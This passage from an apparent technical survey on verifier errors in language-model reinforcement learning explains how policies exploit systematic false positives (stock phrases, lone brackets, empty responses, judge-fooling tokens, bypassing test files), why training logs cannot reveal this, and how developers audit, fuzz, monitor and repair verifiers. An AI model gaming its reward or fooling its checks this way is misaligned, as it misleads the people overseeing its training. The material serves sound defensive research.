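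| 11.5 | 50% | 0.70 | 20% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 15 | 89% | 0.93 | 4% | 11% | 0.07 |
| 19.2 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.4% | 1% | 0.01 |

The verifier in this table gives the same verdict on a given response at time 19.2 as at time 0. Its accuracy falls from 99.9 to 1 percent because the policy has shifted to producing the one kind of response that the verifier gets wrong.

J stays above zero in every row, yet the share of correct responses falls from 40 percent to almost zero. A positive J measured before training therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will improve. This doesn't contradict the theory of random errors, because that theory assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response.

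The same rule applies when the verifier accepts the worthless output only some of the time. If it accepts with probability f, the output earns f on average and its log-odds rise at a rate of f − 0.4, so the output spreads only while f is greater than the honest reward. An output that the verifier accepts half the time spreads at a rate of only 0.1 and takes 69 units to reach half of all rollouts. If honest attempts start earning more than 0.5 before then, its share starts to shrink.

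The effect of a 1 percent false-positive rate therefore depends on how the errors are spread across wrong responses. If the verifier accepts each wrong response with a probability of 1 percent, f is 0.01 for all of them, and they earn less reward on average than honest attempts on nearly every problem. If it always accepts one kind of wrong response that makes up 1 percent of the total, and rejects the rest, f is 1 for that kind, which then earns more on average than honest attempts on every problem that the policy doesn't already solve every time.

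The threshold may also explain a follow-up experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. When "python" earned the false reward 80 percent of the time instead of always, training was very slow but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model got worse until about step 100, then began to recover. At 50 percent, the policy didn't exploit the error at all and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but the conditional advantage uses the true verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the verifier errs. It seems more likely that honest attempts, which reach about 90 percent accuracy in these experiments, soon earned more reward than the trigger did.

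The model is crude. It predicts that "let me verify" should have spread, since the verifier always accepted it and honest attempts started at about 20 percent, but in the real run it disappeared. The model leaves out that a real policy gets better at honest attempts as it trains, and that the same weights control everything it writes. Its timing is also uncertain. In the equation that Rad and colleagues give for plain GRPO, a rare habit grows far more slowly, and the same output would need about 1,500 units to reach 1 percent of rollouts and about 1,700 to reach half. A developer would see little change in reward for a long time, then a sudden jump.

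Policies have settled on outputs as simple as the lone bracket that fooled a fine-tuned judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94 percent of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study they cite, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer who sees no hacking in one run may just have been lucky.

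### When the share of accepted errors grows

Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition for any policy that training can adjust smoothly. They divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that group more likely as quickly as possible. If q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then q grows whenever

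(s<sub>H</sub> − s<sub>G</sub>) · (s<sub>G</sub> − s<sub>N</sub>) + q × |s<sub>H</sub> − s<sub>G</sub>|² > 0

The first term, which the paper calls leakage, measures how much learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to correct responses. It can be positive or negative. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors earn the same reward as correct responses, so they influence the update in proportion to how common they are. If leakage is negative enough, it outweighs hack bias.

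Two simple cases show how much the first term matters. Suppose a policy can write only three responses, one of each kind, and has a separate parameter for the probability of each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the error share grows only if more than half of the accepted responses are already wrong. In the model with two habits, the first term is zero. That policy can't get better at honest attempts, so making them more common produces correct and rejected answers in the same proportion as before. The error share then grows from any starting point, however small.

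A real policy is somewhere in between. If it can learn to solve the problems, it can earn more reward without relying on verifier errors, and if the verifier accepts only a few wrong answers, the policy may never learn to produce them regularly.

Moya and colleagues saw this in small simulations. When 10 percent of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together throughout. When 30 percent were wrong, correctness rose and then fell. When half were wrong, correctness fell from the beginning. The condition applies only to the policy at one moment, so a favourable value early in training doesn't mean that the error share will never grow. The derivation also assumes a fixed verifier.

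### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

In the table of the two habits, the average reward rises smoothly from 0.40 to 0.99. A policy that was rapidly learning to solve the problems could produce the same curve. Moya and colleagues prove that we couldn't distinguish the two cases even with a more detailed log.

One argument compares two situations with the same verifier, the same problems and the same untrained policy. In one, every response that the verifier accepts is correct. In the other, some of the accepted responses are wrong. The training program receives only the verdicts, which are identical in both situations, so it produces the same rollouts with the same probabilities, calculates the same gradients and ends with the same policy.

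A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both situations. If it catches 90 percent of the runs that contain accepted errors, it also raises a false alarm in 90 percent of the runs that contain none. Even a developer who knows that some accepted responses are wrong can't tell from the record which ones, because the same record is possible whether any given accepted response is correct or not.

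The proof assumes that the record contains no evidence of correctness apart from the verdicts. In practice, somebody who reads the rollouts can use knowledge that the verifier didn't have, for example to see that a lone bracket isn't an answer or to calculate that −33.054 is wrong. Reward hacking can therefore still be detected, but a rising reward, a stable run or a normal response length can't show that the accepted answers are right. Detecting errors reliably takes some trusted labels from outside.

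### Training runs that survived their errors

Systematic verifier errors do not always lead to reward hacking. The best evidence comes from Zhang, who found false positives but no reward hacking when training with only a few tests per coding task. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ supplies about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained one set of policies to pass the original tests and another to pass the extra ones, and kept everything else the same. Zhang used 250 training tasks and did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

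The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On new tasks, which Zhang scored with the extra tests, they were only 0.20 points behind, with a 90 percent interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Still, a review of all 2,821 false positives found that about 48 percent were actually wrong programs. Most of the others came from faults in the extra tests, time limits and similar causes.

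Because 400 steps may have been too few for the share of false positives to grow, Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps, with three runs each. The share did not grow in either model. The evidence is strong for deepseek-coder-1.3b, but the experiment had a nearly two-in-three chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B.

The growth rule suggests why the false positives didn't spread. On the task where they were most persistent, all 55 wrong programs were different. A program that wrongly passes three weak tests on one task earns no reward on the other 249, so the policy had no general habit to learn. The results don't show what would happen with a larger model that could find a general trick. Both sets of policies also improved by less than three points on new tasks, so there was little improvement to lose.

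Wrong reference answers do a bit more damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct references with the model's own mistakes. Accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors are systematic, but each applies to only one problem, so the policy can't carry it over to others.

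There is also evidence that a judge's accuracy is useful to know on its own. Gupta and Joshi report that in an experiment by Yan and colleagues, judges with an accuracy of 92 percent or more improved a policy, while judges at 81 percent or less left it worse than before training. If the 81 percent comes from Yan and colleagues' standard test, in which half the responses were correct, J is 2 × 0.81 − 1, or 0.62. A policy should learn fairly well from a verifier with random errors and that J, so the judges' errors must have followed some pattern, or something else in the training must have gone wrong.

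Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies they surveyed that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors tied to particular problems reduce accuracy somewhat, and errors that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus and collapse. Within each kind, the rate still affects the amount of damage. This conclusion fits the results above better than any ranking by accuracy would. However, Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, so their survey isn't fully independent confirmation.

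### Gains from random rewards

For one popular family of models, a policy's improvement during training doesn't show that the verifier was good enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on the correct answers. A random reward has a J of zero, so according to the theory the policy should have learned nothing.

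Llama and OLMo models gained little from the same treatment or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Researchers have offered three explanations:

- GRPO's clipping rule favours responses that the model already tends to write. For this model, those are solutions written in the style of code, which happen to work well.
- The model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
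- Strong models improve anyway. On this view the clipping effect is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family gain from random rewards too.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute is unresolved. It matters here because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. If such a policy gains 20 points when trained with a poor verifier, the verifier may have contributed very little to the gain.

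Training can also raise a score just by making a model more consistent. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6 percent of the decimal sums in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* at the usual sampling setting and 53.3 percent at a less random one. It reached 64.3 percent when trained with a verifier that rewarded "Certainly", a gain of 43.7 points over the first figure but only 11 over the second.

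Some of the evidence avoids these problems. The decimal sums were newly generated, so the models can't have memorised them. In the code experiments by Rad and colleagues, the verifier with a J of zero gave random rewards, and it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Zhang's comparison is more vulnerable to them, because if part of the Qwen model's gain didn't depend on the reward, the two sets of policies would look alike regardless of the tests. But the gap was also small in the two models from other families.

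## Testing a verifier and watching it during training

The training record can't show which errors the verifier accepted, so a developer needs some trusted labels. It makes sense to collect the first batch before training, when the only consequence of a flaw in the verifier is the time needed to fix it.

### Measuring the two error rates

To test a verifier, the developer has the starting policy answer a sample of the training problems, then grades the responses with both the verifier and a trusted check. The trusted check can be a person, an exact calculation or a much stronger model that has the reference answer. The developer counts the verifier's false positives and false negatives separately.

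False negatives need the smaller sample. Rule-based checkers often reject around 10 percent of correct answers, and 400 correct responses are enough to measure a rate of that size to within about 3 percentage points. False positives can do damage at much lower rates. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that the verifier rejects all n wrong responses in a sample is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on f, with 95 percent confidence, of roughly 3/n:

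| Wrong responses tested, none accepted | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single acceptance among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

A policy that is right 60 percent of the time needs 7,500 responses to produce 3,000 wrong ones, and labeling all 7,500 by hand would take 125 hours at a minute each. People only have to read the responses the verifier accepts, because a rejected response can't be a false positive, plus a small sample of the rejected ones to estimate false negatives. On harder problems, where the policy is right 10 percent of the time, it would need about 3,300 responses to produce 3,000 wrong ones, and the verifier would accept around 330. Reading those takes five or six hours, but the result applies only to hard problems.

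The formula also assumes that the responses are independent, but rollouts for the same problem are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures across eight rollouts. At that correlation, 3,000 wrong responses in groups of eight provide about as much information as 640 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 0.5 percent. Using one response per problem avoids this correlation.

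Even a perfect score on 3,000 responses applies only to what the policy writes now. Suppose the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong response, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the policy's wrong responses. A sample of 3,000 wrong responses has a 74 percent chance of containing none of that kind. A training run with 300 wrong rollouts per step would produce one about every 33 steps, and each time the update would make that kind of response more likely. If the policy doesn't yet write such responses, even a very large sample of its current output won't contain one.

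Testing a verifier on responses from other models helps a little, especially if they come from stronger models or earlier training runs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones. A developer who tested it only on responses from a weak starting policy would have greatly overestimated its ability to catch a stronger policy's errors.

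### Searching for wrong answers that pass

A developer can also write wrong answers on purpose, so nobody has to label them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this with a technique called fuzzing, in a test that runs before training and needs no GPU. A program takes tasks with known answers and generates altered responses, such as one that gives two contradictory final answers. It passes each response to the verifier and to a stricter version of it, then saves both verdicts. The cases that only the original verifier accepts show the developer what to fix.

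Ray built simple verifiers with common faults and repaired them one check at a time. These are the results for arithmetic, on 120 wrong responses:

| Arithmetic verifier | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Takes the first number anywhere in the response | 100 |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Also uses a tight numerical tolerance | 0 |

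The check for contradictions made no difference, but it might have if Ray had added it first. The code verifier originally accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, some of which just printed the expected text. Requiring the program to return the right value reduced the number accepted to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

A false-acceptance rate of zero can also mean that the test didn't work. Ray gave jsonschema, an open-source checker for structured data, 80 invalid requests to use a software tool. It accepted none of them, but it also failed to parse any of them. A test report should therefore include the share of responses that the verifier could parse.

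Whether a verifier has made an error can depend on what the developer wants. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the right value without stating it as the final answer, so a developer who only cares about the value might accept them. A stricter checker based on SymPy rejected all ten. Ray presents this as a trade-off because the stricter checker accepts a narrower range of responses, but in this test it still accepted all 40 correct ones.

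In all 100 arithmetic trials, a search using only the rewards needed at most four attempts to find a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. But Ray had planted the verifier's faults, and the search chose from a fixed set of response templates, so passing this test shows only that a verifier doesn't have those particular faults.

For a language-model judge, the list should include the blank responses, single symbols and stock openings that fooled judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Gupta and Joshi also describe *AdvJudge-Zero*, which searched for misleading tokens among those the judge was likely to write. These tokens pushed the false-positive rate above 90 percent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions had less effect, but still fooled some judges 58 percent of the time.

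### Comparing the reward with a trusted check

Once training starts, the developer needs to score a sample of responses with the trusted check at regular intervals and plot the scores beside the training reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* used 1,000 problems at each checkpoint. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 300 medical and 300 science prompts every 25 training iterations.

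The verifier and the trusted check should score the same responses, because this makes the gap between their scores much easier to measure. Suppose 3 percent of responses are false positives and 2 percent are false negatives. In a sample of 1,000, the verifier's score will be about one point higher than the trusted score, with a standard error of about 0.7 points for the gap. The trusted score itself has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. If the gap grows by 3 points from one checkpoint to another, the change is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain a 3-point fall in the trusted score.

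The size of the gap matters less than how it changes. A steady gap may come from errors that the policy isn't exploiting. These are reasonable responses to the main patterns, though the thresholds are a rule of thumb and not the result of an experiment:

| Training reward | Trusted score | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising at about the same rate | Continue |
| Rising | Rising more slowly, so the gap grows | Read the responses on which the two checks disagree |
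| Rising | Flat or falling at two checkpoints in a row, while the gap grows | Stop, and return to the checkpoint with the best trusted score |
| Flat | Rising | Look for correct answers that the verifier rejects |

The second row isn't yet reward hacking, but it is cheaper to find the cause of the growing gap now than after a collapse.

The absence of reward hacking early in training is no reason to stop checking for it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

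The resources needed depend mainly on the trusted check. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* scored the training rollouts themselves, so it needed no extra responses. This works if the policy sees each problem only once. Otherwise, the policy may have memorised the answers, and the developer should also test it on new problems.

The trusted check can itself be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy that learned to refuse harmless requests also fooled their gold judge. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

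Even an accurate trusted check can miss problems if it applies the wrong standard. The medical and science experiments rewarded responses for meeting a list of criteria, called a rubric, and used a panel of models as the trusted check. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in the medical experiment, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent. The stronger gpt-oss-120b showed no such trend. Yet judges who compared whole responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent of prompts. The panel used the same rubric as the training judge, so it couldn't detect what the rubric left out.

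The best protection is to have people read some accepted responses at each checkpoint, without a rubric. Reading a hundred responses at two minutes each takes a little over three hours. A sample this small is not enough to find a rare error, but it is enough to notice that a policy has started refusing requests or answering with a single bracket.

### Repairing the verifier

Fixing the source of an error is usually best. A developer can extend a rule that rejects a common format or correct a wrong reference answer. Gupta and Joshi found no other remedy that worked for wrong references.

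For code, the difficulty is knowing which tests to fix. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang's audit of 16 solutions per task predicted where weak tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the expected false positives.

Repairs can introduce new errors. In one study, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote as repairs wrongly rejected the known correct solution. The same study repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60, using a loop that ran the repairs in an isolated environment. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates both the search for exploits and the repairs. Its method reviews each change, confirms that known legitimate solutions still pass, and has a model attempt the task afresh to check that it can still be solved honestly. The same precautions would help with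 a mathematics checker, where a repair that blocks one wrong answer can easily block several right ones.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for AI agents that use simulated phone apps. It compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of required actions. It matches fixed details exactly and uses a language model to judge free text. After a policy learned to exploit the language-model judge, the team repaired it and added checks against hacking.

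The combined verifier agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 records of agents' actions, compared with 72 percent for a language model alone. The published precision and recall imply that about 310 of the records were failures. The language model alone accepted about a third of these, and the combined verifier accepted only one or two. With so few failures in the test, the combined verifier's true false-positive rate could still be around 2 percent. The figures also don't show whether another policy could get around the new checks.

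A developer can also retrain a judge on the responses it wrongly accepted, labelled as incorrect. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, this reduced the mean number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few very bad runs had inflated the original mean. Retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new tokens that the retrained judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. Each round of retraining therefore needs a new search, since the judge will do well on the examples it was just trained on.

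### Correcting the update for known error rates

If the verifier can't be repaired, a developer who knows its error rates can adjust the rewards instead. Cai and colleagues derive two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

where FNR is the false-negative rate. With an FPR of 10 percent and an FNR of 20 percent, an accepted response gets 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A correct response is accepted 80 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. The average for a wrong response is 0. These are the rewards that a perfect verifier would give.

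In GRPO, the developer has to apply the correction after normalizing the rewards within each group. The correction only shifts and scales the rewards, so if it were applied earlier, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

The forward correction needs only the FNR. It weights accepted responses by the FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. Correct responses then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while wrong ones average −0.7, so the update pushes the policy away from wrong responses. This method is more useful in practice because the FNR of a rule-based checker is easier to estimate. Cai and colleagues estimate it during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV and counting how many it accepts.

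In tests with four small models on six mathematics benchmarks, the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. Using TinyV to recheck rejected answers without correcting the update did worse than the rule alone for three of the four models, so the gains reported for hybrid verifiers don't appear in every set-up.

Both corrections assume random errors. If a verifier accepts every response containing a certain word, the backward correction gives each of those responses a reward of 1.29, and the policy still learns to use the word. Cai and colleagues tested one case that breaks this assumption, in which the false-negative rate was 5 percent for some answer formats and 45 percent for others. Average accuracy was 20.3 percent before training, 17.6 percent after training without a correction and 31.9 percent after training with the forward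 correction. But the false-positive rate was 20 percent for every format, so the policy couldn't earn more false rewards by changing its format.

Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false positives that a policy can exploit. They also report that the forward correction failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. These corrections are therefore most useful against errors that do relatively little harm.

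### Adding trusted labels to the training signal

Trusted labels can also guide the updates directly. Moya and colleagues use them in what they call projected audit correction. An audit reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. The method works out how to change the model's weights to make the audited errors less likely, then removes any part of that change that would affect how fast the acceptance rate is rising. In symbols, it adds the following to the normal update:

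−λ × (h − (h · g / |g|²) × g)

Here g is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, h is the direction that makes audited errors more common, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If acceptance keeps rising at the same rate while errors become less common, the increase must come from correct responses. This again assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Lowering the probability of audited errors without the projection can also suppress correct responses that resemble them.

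The researchers tried this on the small model that had learned to copy misleading hints in a digit-replacement task. Without audits, 2.2 percent of its responses to test prompts were correct. The figure was 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted response and 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter of them.

The result for the random quarter matters more, because a developer who can audit every accepted response could just use the audits as the reward. With 512 rollouts per step and 60 percent accepted, auditing a quarter still means about 77 audits per step, or 38,000 over 500 steps. People can't do that many, so the method needs an automatic check that is reliable but too slow or expensive to run on every accepted response. Smaller samples are possible in theory, but they give noisier corrections, and the audits have to catch new kinds of error as the policy changes.

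A simpler approach is to alternate between the flawed verifier and an accurate one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tried this on its decimal sums. Using the accurate verifier once every 10 steps was enough to turn plateaus into delays. When the planted error caused a collapse, that frequency only slowed the decline, and the accurate verifier had to be used every 2 steps to prevent it.

In most cases the policy still learned to trigger the error, but while solving the problem correctly. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so the policy learned only from the steps with the accurate verifier. A developer who alternates every 2 steps may therefore waste half of the training run. Alternation also trains the policy on the trusted check, so the developer needs a different one to monitor the run.

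### Matching the verifier to the task

All of this testing is easier if the developer starts with a verifier that suits the form of the answer. The table gives a sensible starting point for each kind of task and the fault to look for first:

| Task | Starting choice | Likely error | Check to run before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short numeric answers | A rule that parses mathematics | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms | Rewrite reference answers in equivalent forms, and try near misses such as off-by-one answers |
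| Free-form answers | A rule, with a judge that sees the reference answer and rechecks rejections | The judge accepts empty or meaningless responses | Try blank responses, single symbols, stock openings and fluent wrong answers |
| Proofs in ordinary language | A model that grades the whole proof | Accepts a gap hidden by confident wording | Remove or break a step in correct proofs and see whether the grade falls |
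| Formal proofs | Lean, with statements that people have checked | The formal statement doesn't match the problem | Compare each statement with the original, and confirm that its conditions can be met |
| Code | Hidden tests, in an environment where the policy can't change them | Accepts wrong programs that pass thin tests | Run many extra tests on accepted programs, and try to alter or bypass the test files |
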